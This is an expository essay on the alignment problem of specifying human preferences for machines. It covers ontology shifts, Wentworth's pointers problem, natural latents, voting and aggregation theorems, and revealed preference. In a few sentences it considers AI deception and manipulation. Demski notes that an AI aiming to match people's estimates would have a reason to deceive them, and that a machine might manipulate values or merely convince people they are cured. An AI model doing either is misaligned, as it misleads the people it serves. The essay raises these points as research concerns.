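In April 2010 Nesov proposed leaving the world out of the domain of preferences. He considered an agent that is a program running on an ordinary computer. The agent's *syntactic preference* is an order on the strategies available to it.

Suppose the program that handles Ana's job offers can receive only two messages, "20 hours" and "60 hours", and can answer each with "accept" or "decline". It has four possible strategies: always accept, always decline, accept only "20 hours", or accept only "60 hours". Its syntactic preference is a ranking of these four, which might put accepting only "20 hours" first and accepting only "60 hours" last. The ranking refers only to messages and replies, not to jobs, atoms or ghosts, so no discovery about the world can make it meaningless.

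Nesov brought the world back in a second step, which he compared to interpretation in logic. A logician can state rules for the symbol "<" before deciding whether it compares numbers or dates. Similarly, one can place the agent in any "world program" and see what each strategy leads to there. In one world program the message "20 hours" comes from an honest firm, and in another from a fraudster. The order on strategies then becomes an order on what happens across all the world programs. A single world program wouldn't be enough, because if the 60-hour offer never arrives in it, two strategies that differ only in their answer to that offer have the same outcome, although the agent may strictly prefer one. Nesov could use whichever world programs were convenient without asking whether the real world was among them.

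The first of Dai's two objections was that his own preferences seemed to depend on the ultimate nature of reality. He was inclined to think that reality consists of all possible mathematical structures, but he didn't know exactly what that meant, and until he did, he wouldn't know what he preferred. What would happen if someone extracted his preferences before he had worked it out?

Nesov replied that designers should leave such questions to the machine, which would investigate the nature of reality as Dai would and act on what it found. Dai may not know the answer, but he may know how he would look for it, and Nesov thought this process of discovery was enough to define the preference. On this view, nobody has to compute a preference in advance, but any flaw in how Dai would investigate becomes part of the definition of what he wants.

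Dai's second objection was that an order on strategies might include mistakes, since people act as they do partly because they run out of time to think or their brains malfunction. Dai asked how one could separate these errors from true preferences. Nesov said he had solved this a few days earlier. He argued that human preference is largely about consequences in the world, which includes the machine's hardware. A machine that correctly implements a human preference will therefore rank outcomes partly by whether its hardware works, even though the preference's formal definition doesn't refer to hardware.

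This explains how a machine that already has the right preference could guard against its own malfunctions. But Dai had also asked about mistakes made by the person whose preference is being extracted. If Ana accepts a 60-hour job because she misread the contract, the machine needs some way to identify "accept" as an error before it finalises its ranking of strategies. Nesov's reply doesn't provide one, and he admitted in the same discussion that he had only vague ideas about how to extract a preference.

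Dai suggested two other ways to deal with the ontology problem. People seem able to carry their preferences from one ontology to another, so one could find out how they do it and program that into the machine. Or one could work out the correct ontology and translate human preferences into it. Nesov accepted that such approaches might conceivably work, but claimed that his own had an advantage because programs and strategies are well-understood objects, whereas nobody can yet say exactly what "all mathematical structures" are.

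That is an advantage for the structure problem, but it may be a disadvantage for the extraction problem, because people don't have opinions about strategies as such. Ana can say she would rather have more free time. But to turn this into a ranking of everything her machine might output in response to every possible input, someone has to work out which outputs lead to free time, and that depends on what the world is like.

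### Values over things nobody observes

*The Pointers Problem* (John Wentworth, 2020) restates the problem from the point of view of the person the machine is supposed to help. Wentworth assumes that she is a perfect Bayesian, who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. She has a model of how things in the world cause one another, and she chooses the action with the highest expected utility. He makes these assumptions to show that the problem remains even without human irrationality.

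Most of the quantities in her model are *latent variables*, which she infers rather than observes. Her eyes register light, and from it she infers trees, cars and other people. Her utility function takes these latent variables as inputs. She wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy. If someone went missing ten years ago, she may want that person to have had a good life since, although she will never find out.

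She needn't calculate her utility, or even think of everything it depends on. If she cares about the happiness of everyone alive but her choice affects only her father, she can compare what each option does for him and ignore the rest of the sum. So her utility function can include the happiness of a stranger she has never heard of, even if she never estimates it.

Wentworth illustrates the difficulty with two examples. In the first, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country she rarely hears about. Unless the AI already knows that this matters, the pictures probably won't show it, and she will rank that world about as high as a similar one without the genocide. In a few other worlds, the pictures include a news broadcast showing mass graves, and she ranks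 those worlds low. The AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

The AI has learned her *estimate* of how good each world is, but she wanted it to act on how good the world actually is. Telling it to aim for the actual value of her utility function may not solve the problem, because that value may not exist. Suppose she values the happiness of ghosts. She wants them to be happy, not just to believe that they are. But since there are no ghosts, her utility function has no actual value for the AI to aim at. Wentworth calls it a "type error" to speak of values being satisfied outside the model in which they are defined. In programming, a type error means giving a function the wrong kind of input, such as a word where it needs a number.

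The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means here. These variables feel to the person like pointers to real things.

Wentworth also considers whether the AI could avoid the problem by describing its possible actions and letting her rank them, and he raises three objections. She would have to predict everything each action leads to, which takes more processing power than she has. Her model of the world may not be accurate enough, however long she thinks. And some actions may not fit into her model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

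The AI needs a model to predict how its actions affect the things she values, but neither her model nor its own is adequate. Hers will give bad predictions wherever she is wrong about the world. The AI's own model will predict better, but it may not define the latent variables that her values depend on. Including her and her belief in ghosts in an accurate model of the world would only tell the AI what she believes. The AI would still need a rule for deciding which facts about a world without ghosts should count in favour of an action that she wants for the ghosts' sake.

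A commenter asked whether the problem would remain with an alien who had learned exactly what humans mean by happiness but didn't care about it. Wentworth answered that the lack of a matching concept is only one part of the pointers problem. People also have to specify what they mean precisely enough for a machine to act on it, and getting the machine to follow the specification is a further problem. He added that we don't even understand "the type signature of 'wanting things'". A function's type signature states what kind of input it takes and output it gives. The output of Ana's utility function is a number, but the proposals so far differ on whether the input is states of a model, execution histories, strategies or latent variables.

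### What if the ghosts matter a great deal?

It may seem that ghosts should cause no trouble. If there are none, nobody has to worry about whether they are happy.

Abram Demski, from whom Wentworth had borrowed the term "pointers", addressed this reaction in January 2021 with a harder version of the example. In his version, nearly everyone you know tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and you justify being honest, working hard and not murdering your relatives in the same way. If you found out that there were no ghosts, your beliefs would no longer fit together. You would eventually settle on something, and a good enough model of you could predict what. But you don't now trust that it would be right, and you would want to think it through with better reasoning than you have. A machine that predicted your reaction and treated it as your true preference would ignore this.

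One commenter on Demski's post was less worried, arguing that if Ana learns there are no ghosts, the ghost variable in her model takes the value "false", and most of her values will guide her as before because they don't depend on it. Another commenter thought the example didn't need such high stakes. When a person lights incense for the ghosts, something else must explain the behaviour, since the ghosts aren't there to cause it. She may like the smell or want to follow custom, and it isn't obvious whether a helper should count those motives among her values.

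Demski distinguished several problems that people confuse in discussions of pointers. One is that humans lack the processing power to evaluate their own values properly, and it is hard to say what a better evaluation would be. Another is how to give a machine the goal of serving human values when it doesn't yet have a full description of them. A machine might also satisfy our values by manipulating them, and behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person values. He thought Wentworth's post was mainly about another problem, the mismatch between two ontologies.

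Demski illustrated the mismatch with depression. Many psychologists believe that depression is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as a single hidden cause of many symptoms. In the example, people who can't hold all these links in mind simply want depression gone, and an AI understands every link but has no variable for depression itself. The AI should neither merely convince them that they are cured nor fall back on their cruder model.

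One could look for the most faithful translation between the two models, as de Blanc did with his corridors. Demski had two reservations. There may be no good translation, in which case the machine ought to recognise this and not use the least bad one. He also saw no strong reason why the people being helped should want a translation. They can reasonably want the AI to keep track of depression better than they do, by their own standards of what that means. They might trust a psychiatrist in this way if she was also a trained philosopher and had won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. They would rely on her judgement of how depressed someone is even where it differed from their own.

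So Demski proposed that an AI should maximise human values according to whichever models best track what we care about, judged by our own beliefs about what good tracking is. He added that the AI's estimates should correlate with the truth as we conceive of it rather than with our estimates, because an AI that aimed to match our estimates would have a reason to deceive us. This proposal lets Ana benefit from a model she couldn't have built, but she has to be right about whom to trust, and she can't check the AI's estimates against the truth.

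### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

The problem would be much easier if different minds tended to form the same latent variables. Wentworth thinks they often do. Trees all over the Earth share a pattern, and examining one tells you something about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern. The hypothesis of *natural abstraction* is that many different kinds of minds in the same environment will converge on roughly the same concepts.

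One mind's concepts aren't guaranteed to have counterparts in another's, even if the two agree in all their predictions. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same series of numbers equally well. Alice thinks of the numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob uses a complicated neural network. Bob's network may contain nothing that corresponds to the bias of Alice's die.

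*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that Alice can be sure her latent variable is a function of Bob's if three conditions hold. The first is that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The second is *mediation*, which means that once you know either agent's latent variable, learning X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂. The third is *redundancy*, which means that you can work out Alice's latent variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

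Temperature is the standard example. You can determine the temperature of a gas in equilibrium very precisely from either of two well-separated portions. Once you know the temperature, you can learn practically nothing about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion from those in the other.

The theorem states that Alice's latent variable is certain to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable he uses within these assumptions, if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is enough because Bob's latent variable mediates between the two parts, so it must contain any information they share. Alice's can be worked out from either part, so it consists of shared information, and Bob's must therefore contain it. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once X₁ is known. If Alice's latent variable is a function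 of Bob's even then, it can be computed from X₁. The same argument applies to X₂, so hers must be redundant.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. By the theorem, someone who knew the coin's bias would have, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

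Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose Ana smiles on half of all Mondays and half of all Tuesdays, and the two days match in three weeks out of four. All four combinations occur, so the only thing one can work out with certainty from Monday alone, and also from Tuesday alone, is a constant. A constant can't explain why the days tend to match, so there is no exact natural latent here. Long stretches of days might still reveal an approximate one, such as a generally cheerful disposition.

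Some of the theorem's assumptions are also hardest to meet where the pointers problem is most serious. For example, the two agents must agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, but Wentworth's original worry was about a machine that predicts the world better than the person does. Even where they agree, a translation may not preserve what she cares about. Suppose that Ana's attic creaks and its lamp flickers on the same nights. She thinks her grandmother's ghost is restless, while the AI attributes both to a draught. If "restless" is a natural latent over the creaking and the flickering, the theorem guarantees that the AI can compute it from the draught. The AI could then seal the window to keep the ghost calm by a measure that matches Ana's variable exactly, but she would not recognise this as being good to her grandmother.

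Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. There may be a great many candidates. Adragna, a research fellow who has studied the assumptions behind the hypothesis, points out that a collection of N dogs gives rise to the natural latent "dog", but that one can also ask what the members of each subset share. Twenty dogs have more than a million subsets. This leaves open which of these latents we should expect an advanced AI to learn.

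In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents a major foothold on the problem and say they are now looking for the next one. By their account, the theory can identify which information matters over long distances and times, and to some extent how to divide a system into parts, such as the wires and transistors of a circuit. It explains much less about how minds represent that information, or about the laws that relate high-level quantities to each other. They understand even less about how a neural network comes to represent the structure of its environment, which one would need to know to find Ana's concepts inside a trained model.

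A commenter on the update doubted that this programme could capture human values even if it succeeded. Temperature is a property of the gas, whoever measures it, but concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them, so they could be natural for humans and much less so for an AI. The commenter also thought that Wentworth and Lorell had moved too quickly from a few examples to a general theory. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, makes a similar complaint. It reports big gaps in the literature on natural latents and criticises both the choice of examples and the hand-waving that connects them to the mathematics.

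Some evidence suggests that concepts converge in practice. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already have a good idea of what a word might refer to. They also cite research that found apparently human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks, and signs that different modern networks converge on similar internal representations. However, researchers who compared how language models and people categorise objects found some surprising differences, which they published in May 2026. Some models classed "words" as vehicles or clothing, several vegetables as fruit, and things that aren't weapons as weapons.

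Tools for looking at a model's concepts directly are also improving. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that describes a language model's internal states in ordinary language. A description might show that a model has a concept labelled "free time". Before relying on that concept to choose between Ana's offers, someone would need to know whether it includes evenings when she is at home but on call, and whether Ana would count those evenings as free time herself.

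## How do several preferences combine into one?

Even with exact definitions of what Ana means by pay and by free time, a machine would need a way to combine the two into one ranking of jobs. Groups making a joint decision face the same task, and most of the theorems about it come from the study of voting. Here the "voters" are mainly one person's concerns, which makes some of the theorems' assumptions more plausible and others less so.

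Choosing the combined ranking that would be best for Ana runs into Nesov's objection that judging by a preference already held can only return that preference. If we judge every possible combined ranking only by how much pay it would bring her, the winner is the ranking that ignores free time, and judging only by free time likewise picks the one that ignores pay. If Ana already has an overall ranking of jobs, judging by it returns the same ranking, so there was nothing left to combine.

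Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho have since formalised how someone with a given preference might rank other preference orderings. One of their axioms is disagreement aversion, and no ordering disagrees with itself. Nesov thought it might be better to ask for a *fair* way of combining two preferences, though he doubted that fairness was relevant.

So the standard for a good combination has to come from outside the preferences being combined. Ana may have a meta-preference, such as "never let money decide", but that is one more preference, and if it conflicts with her others, she still needs a way to combine them. Theorists have mostly approached the problem by listing conditions that any acceptable rule should meet and then proving which rules meet them.

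### Three rules

For this section, let offer B pay much less than before.

| Offer | Pay score | Free-time score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

*Unanimity* ranks one offer at least as high as another exactly when the first scores at least as high on every concern. Like the set of utility functions, it leaves A unranked against B and C. The rule never overrides a concern, but it can't rank offers when Ana's concerns conflict, which is when she most needs a ranking.

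Unanimity can even produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent comparing three boxes, each holding a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ornament is nicer and the other two colours are equally attractive. She likewise prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ornament, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue one. No colour counts against any of these preferences. Her comparisons within each colour are already intransitive. For example, she likes the red ornament in box 1 better than the one in box 2, but finds the one in box 3 exactly as attractive as either. Unanimity guarantees a transitive result only if the comparisons within each concern are transitive.

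*Strict priority*, also called the lexicographic rule, puts the concerns in order and uses a lower one only to break ties in those above it. Ana's ranking is A, B, C, D if pay comes first, and B, C, A, D if free time does. Either way the ranking is complete, but no gain in the lower concern can make up for even the smallest loss in the higher one.

This causes problems with gambles. Suppose Ana compares gambles by average pay, and by average free time if average pay is equal. A 10% chance of A, with D otherwise, averages 1 in pay. B also averages 1 but has more free time, so Ana prefers B to the gamble. She prefers the gamble to C, which pays nothing. The continuity axiom then requires her to prefer some mixture of B and C to the gamble. But every mixture that includes C averages less than 1 in pay, so she prefers the gamble to all of them. Her preferences over gambles therefore have no von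 Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, even though they are complete and transitive.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, so a large gain in one concern can make up for a small loss in another. With equal weights on the scores in the table, B gets 11 and A gets 10. But if pay ran from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, A would get 20 and B would get 12.

### Arrow's theorem

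In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining rankings can have a few properties that each seem reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists them as four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule must handle any coherent individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the combined ranking must put x above y.
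- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the combined ranking compares x and y may depend only on how each individual compares x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be no individual whose strict preferences the combined ranking always follows.

If there are at least three options and finitely many voters, no rule meets all four conditions and always returns a complete and transitive ranking.

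Majority rule shows the conflict. Suppose Ana compares three flats, X, Y and Z. From best to worst, the flats rank Z, Y, X on rent; X, Z, Y on light; and Y, X, Z on quiet. Two of the three concerns favour Y over X, two favour Z over Y, and two favour X over Z. Majority rule meets all four conditions here, but it returns a cycle.

One option is to use majority rule only where it doesn't cycle. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) argues that such restricted rules are not a practical way out, because they are undefined for some collections of ballots. A designer could check in advance whether Ana's concerns produce a cycle over the flats now on the market, but couldn't check this for flats that haven't been built yet.

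One could also give up completeness, but this allows the unanimity rule and little else. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) generalises Arrow's theorem to other kinds of relation and identifies conditions under which only "oligarchies" are possible. An oligarchy selects some of the voters and keeps only the comparisons on which all the selected voters agree.

Others blame the independence condition. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls it unjustifiably strong and argues that the impossibility disappears if the condition is suitably modified, even when further conditions that characterise majority rule are added. His talk draws on a paper about Borda's rule, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. For Ana's four jobs, A gets three points for pay and none for free time, while B gets two for each, so B wins by 4 to 3. If C and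 D are removed, A and B tie with one point each. Borda's rule therefore makes the comparison of A with B depend on whether C and D are on the list, even though Ana would take neither.

Arrow's conditions seem less compelling when applied to one person's concerns than to a group of voters. A dictator wrongs the people whose wishes never count, but Ana wrongs nobody by always putting her health first, though she may be unwise to. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, attributes Arrow's result to two constraints that may not apply to AI systems: one can't compare the preferences of different people, and voters need an incentive to be honest. Arrow doesn't mention dishonest voters in his proof, but the risk that people will exaggerate is a good reason to ask them only for rankings. That risk doesn't arise among Ana's own concerns, and she can often say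 how much extra rent she would pay for a brighter flat.

Utility functions alone don't provide that comparison, because the unit of each is arbitrary. The theorem applies unless there is some common measure.

### Combining rankings without measuring strength

*Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* (Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens, 2002) shows that the lexicographic rule is the only way of combining preference relations that satisfies certain natural conditions similar to Arrow's. This result seems at first to support strict priority.

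Their version of the rule is more general than a list of concerns in order of importance. They showed that two operators can express any arrangement of priorities. "But" puts one relation above another, and "on the other hand" gives two relations equal standing and keeps only the comparisons that both contain. For example, Ana might put health first, with pay and free time sharing second place. If two jobs are equally healthy, the combined relation then ranks one higher only if it is better on pay or free time and no worse on the other. Unanimity is the special case in which no concern has priority.

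*Priority Product Update as Social Choice* (2007) builds on their analysis and shows which conditions force strict priority between two relations. Each relation can treat a pair of options in four ways: it can favour either option, be indifferent or leave them unranked. The rule must satisfy the following conditions:

- It treats all options alike, whatever their names.
- Its verdict on a pair depends only on the two relations' verdicts on that pair.
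- If one relation is indifferent, the other decides.
- The verdict is always one that at least one of the relations gives.
- If one relation ever overrules the other, it always does.

Given the first two conditions, the whole rule fits in a table of sixteen cells, one for each pair of verdicts. Agreement between the relations settles some cells, and indifference settles others. In the rest the relations clash, and the last condition means that a relation that prevails in one clash prevails in all of them. If verdicts no longer have to come from one of the relations, but the rule must still respect agreement and be stable in a certain sense, the unanimity rule, which leaves a pair unranked when the relations clash, also becomes possible.

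The result depends mostly on the second condition, which prevents the rule from using the size of a difference. A weighted sum may rank A above B when A pays ten times as much and below B when A pays only slightly more, although the order on each concern is the same in both cases. The condition forbids this. So the theorem shows that a designer who records only the order within each concern can do little except use strict priorities, not that Ana should have them.

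*Preference Queries*, which studies preferences in database searches, points out that giving one transitive preference strict priority over another can produce an intransitive result. This can happen when the higher relation has gaps, meaning pairs it leaves unranked. Let A+ again be A with slightly more pay, and suppose that unanimity between pay and free time comes first and the length of the commute second. A has the shortest commute, then B, then A+. If a program uses the commute whenever the higher relation doesn't favour either job, it will rank A+ above A for the pay, A above B for the commute, and B above A+ for the commute, which is a cycle. The rule in *Priority Product Update as Social Choice* avoids this by letting the commute decide between jobs that Ana finds equally good on the higher relation, but not between jobs that the higher relation leaves unranked.

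### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived the weighted sum from a different set of assumptions. He assumed that each voter's preferences over lotteries and the combined preference all satisfy the four axioms of expected utility. He also assumed that whenever every voter is indifferent between two lotteries, the two rank equally in the combined preference. He proved that the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the voters' utilities, plus a constant. If a lottery that is better for some voters and worse for none must also rank higher in the combined preference, all the weights can be positive.

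To see why, we can describe each lottery by a list of its expected utilities, one for each voter. If two lotteries have the same list, every voter is indifferent between them. The combined preference is then indifferent too, so the combined utility depends only on the list. If we toss a coin to choose between two lotteries, the list for this mixture is the average of their lists, and its combined utility is the average of their combined utilities. The same is true of mixtures in any other proportion, with weighted averages. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant, so the combined utility is a weighted sum of the voters' utilities plus a constant.

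Peter Diamond raised a well-known objection in 1967 about fairness between people. If two people have an equal claim to something they can't share, tossing a coin seems better than giving it to one of them, but a weighted sum can't favour the toss over both outcomes. This matters much less for Ana, whose wish for pay has no claim to fair treatment. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) note in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, citing John Broome, that people who disagree about probabilities can't in general have a group preference that is both coherent and faithful to what they all want. This difficulty is also smaller for Ana, because she can apply the same set of beliefs to all her concerns.

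But the assumption about unanimous indifference becomes harder to accept. Compare a job E, which scores 5 on pay and 5 on free time, with a coin toss between A and C, which also averages 5 on each. If gambles are ranked on each concern by their average score, E and the toss tie on both concerns, so by Harsanyi's assumption Ana must be indifferent between them. But she may have good reason to prefer E. The toss would leave her with either money and no time to enjoy it (job A) or time and no money (job C), while E would give her some of each for certain. Ana can prefer E and still satisfy all the axioms of expected utility. She only denies that one can judge pay and free time separately and then add up the results.

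Where the theorem does apply, it does not determine the weights. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that, apart from ties, an outcome is Pareto optimal (no available alternative is better on one utility function without being worse on another) exactly when it maximises the sum of the utilities on some choice of scales. So an instruction to maximise a sum rules out only outcomes that are not Pareto optimal, and any further guidance has to come from the choice of scales.

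### Choosing the scales

*Normalisation* puts different utility functions on a common scale. The simplest method divides each concern's scores by their range, the difference between the best and worst scores. For Ana's jobs, both ranges are 10, so A gets 1.0 and B gets 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, which ranks B above A.

Alternatively, one can divide by the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. It is about 4.21 for pay and exactly 5 for free time. A then gets 10/4.21, or about 2.38, and B gets 1/4.21 + 10/5, or about 2.24, so A wins.

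Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss these two methods and four others. The table below shows the methods' results for Ana's offers. Results can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

| Divide each concern's scores by | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Best score minus average | 1.38 | 2.14 |
| Average minus worst score | 3.64 | 2.36 |
| Standard deviation | 2.38 | 2.24 |
| Average distance from the median | 3.64 | 2.36 |
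| Average difference between two offers | 1.94 | 1.69 |

A beats B by 9 points on pay, and B beats A by 10 points on free time. So A wins if pay's divisor is less than nine tenths of free time's divisor. The two ranges are equal, so dividing by the range favours B. The standard deviation of pay is smaller than that of free time because three of the four jobs pay almost nothing, while free time splits the jobs into two equal groups at opposite ends of the scale.

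If we remove C and D, which nobody would choose because B beats both, only two options remain. Every reasonable measure of spread is then proportional to the difference between them, which is 9 for pay and 10 for free time. The ratio is exactly nine tenths, so all six methods tie A with B. Although Ana herself doesn't change, the combined preference between A and B thus depends on the scaling rule and on which other jobs are on the list.

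According to Armstrong's article, no normalisation that leads to Pareto outcomes is independent of irrelevant alternatives unless it is dictatorial. None is immune to lying either, which matters when the utility functions belong to different people.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still think that one method is best. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and needs to compare how much is at stake according to each. Their standard, "equal say", is that theories she is equally confident in should have equal influence over her decisions. They suggest, more speculatively, that the same methods could combine goods that have no common measure, such as welfare and the environment.

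They use the case of Sophie to argue against dividing by the range. Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The absolutist theory classes nearly every act as either permitted or forbidden, so the lie is at the bottom of its range. Once the ranges are equal, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian theory. Sophie would have to tell the murderer the truth even if her confidence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

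Their first formal argument treats a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that gave all options the same score would have no say, and the points for all such theories form a line. One can therefore measure a theory's say by the distance from its point to that line. Ordinary distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so theories have equal say when their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) are equal. Other measures of distance lead to using the range of the scores or their average distance from the median instead.

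Another argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose Sophie knows nothing about which theories the rest of her confidence supports, and she raises her confidence in one theory by a tiny amount. Occasionally this changes her decision. To make the chance of such a change the same for every theory, we must equalise the average difference between two options. If we also count how much better the new decision is by the theory's own standard, we must equalise the variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance is the best choice because both lines of argument support it in what they consider their most natural form. Armstrong, who worked on the problem with all three of them, was less satisfied. He writes that the work failed in a certain sense, since it produced no clear winner.

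The case for variance also depends on whether the concerns should have equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that more may be at stake according to some theories than others. Similarly, Ana may care far more about free time than about pay, and the spread of scores across four job offers doesn't measure that. Equalising the variance is a reasonable default if nobody can find out how she weighs the two, but if she has her own exchange rate between them, that should override it.

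Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to calculate the variance over every set of options a person might face, weighted by likelihood, rather than only over the current options. They call the first approach *broad* normalisation and the second *narrow*. Narrow methods can produce cycles. Suppose rent has a weight of 0.4 in Ana's choice of flat, and light and quiet have 0.3 each. If she compares two flats at a time, a narrow method effectively gives the better flat 1 and the worse flat 0 on each concern. Y then beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4, which is the same cycle as under majority rule.

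Broad normalisation removes the influence of C and D as long as the larger set stays fixed, but someone has to specify which jobs Ana might be offered and how likely each is. If free time has a standard deviation of 5 across all those jobs, A wins when the standard deviation of pay is below 4.5 and B wins when it is above. Two economists who disagree about the job market could therefore disagree about which job Ana prefers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit their method is hard to use in practice, and say it is meant as a specification of the right decision rather than a procedure for reaching it.

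Fixed weights can also become unsuitable as circumstances change. Eckersley describes a planner who adds total wellbeing to average wellbeing, with a fixed weight on the average. A weight that seems sensible for today's population may make the average practically irrelevant if new technology allows a much larger population. Similarly, the weight that suits Ana when she can barely pay her rent may not suit her once she is rich.

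### Preferences that depend on one another

Sometimes no set of weights can represent Ana's preferences, because what she wants in one respect depends on what she gets in another. Suppose a job can be in the city or in a village, and she can work in an office or at home. She prefers the city, other things being equal. In the city she would rather work in the office, where she would meet people, but in the village she would rather work at home.

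Computer scientists write down such preferences as a *CP-net*, short for "conditional preference network". It has a node for each feature, arrows to show which features a preference depends on, and a small table at each node. Ana's CP-net has an arrow from place to workplace and contains three statements:

1. City is better than village.
2. If the job is in the city, office is better than home.
3. If the job is in the village, home is better than office.

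Each statement compares jobs that differ in only one feature. Chaining the statements ranks all four jobs: city office, city home, village home, village office.

A utility function can represent this ranking, for example with the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, but not as the sum of one number for the place and another for the workplace. In such a sum, the office's number would have to be higher than home's for city jobs and lower for village jobs, but each number is the same in both. Treating each combination of place and workplace as a single feature would solve this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features with two values each give 1,024 possible jobs. A CP-net can describe preferences over all of them in short tables if each feature depends on only one or two others, but with more features it usually leaves many pairs of jobs unranked.

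*Everything else being equal* (Van Benthem, Roy and Girard, 2007) distinguishes preferences that hold "other things being equal" from those that hold "other things being normal". If Ana prefers higher pay other things being equal, she prefers the better-paid of two jobs that match in every other respect, even if both involve fraud. If she only prefers it other things being normal, her preference doesn't cover jobs that involve fraud. A machine that reads the second kind of preference as the first will apply it to cases she meant to leave out.

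A statement such as "I prefer the office" also compares two groups of situations, those in which she works in the office and those in which she doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) calls the step from comparing single situations to comparing groups *preference lifting*. There is more than one way to do this. She might mean that the best office job is better than the best job at home, or that every office job is better than every job at home. The second is false under her CP-net, where a village office is her worst option.

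*Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (2025) considers a group whose members disagree even about which criteria matter. It proposes a rule for ranking the alternatives from the members' opinions and characterises the rule by five axioms. Such a method still needs criteria that people can assess one at a time.

When features depend on each other in both directions, reasonable answers can form a cycle. Suppose Ana still prefers working in an office if she is in the city and working at home if she is in the village. She would also rather be in the village if she has to work in an office, because it is quiet, and in the city if she works at home, because she would be less lonely. Then village office beats city office, city office beats city home, city home beats village home, and village home beats village office. Each answer makes sense when a program asks about one feature with the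 other fixed, so the cycle is detectable only when all four answers are combined.

Leaving one of the four comparisons open won't solve the problem, because the other three settle it by transitivity. For example, if the program leaves open whether village home beats village office, the other three answers still imply that village office beats village home, which is the opposite of what Ana said. Eckersley proved that a partial ranking can escape a cycle of this kind only by leaving at least two comparisons open. He lists several ways a machine could handle open comparisons, including doing nothing, choosing at random, searching for an option that is clearly better, and asking a person to decide.

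## Can a person's preferences be read off from what they do?

The rules for combining Ana's concerns all require her rankings or scores on each one. Asking her for these takes time, and she may not know the answers. Her choices are easier to collect, but they are evidence of her preferences only if we assume something about how her preferences lead to her choices, and that assumption is hard to choose.

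### What a shopping list reveals

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases, because nobody could measure the utility functions that existing theories of demand relied on. If Ana buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she *reveals* that the basket she bought is at least as good for her as the other. Sydney Afriat turned this idea into a general test in 1967. Suppose Ana buys only bread and coffee, and that more of either is always better for her.

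| Week | Price of a loaf | Price of a coffee | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 loaf, 2 coffees | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 loaves, 1 coffee | 5 | 4 |

In each week she could have bought the other week's basket and had a euro left over, so her purchases reveal a strict preference for each basket over the other. No utility function can represent both preferences. Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function on which more is better if and only if the list contains no such cycle of any length. This is the same kind of condition as Suzumura consistency, applied to purchases.

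Revealed preference assumes that Ana always buys the best basket she can afford. If she fails the test, she may have made a mistake, or her tastes may have changed between the two weeks, and her purchases don't show which. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a shopper who buys the same things every week without thinking will pass. Some of what Ana values, such as a good life for a friend who vanished years ago, never affects what she buys.

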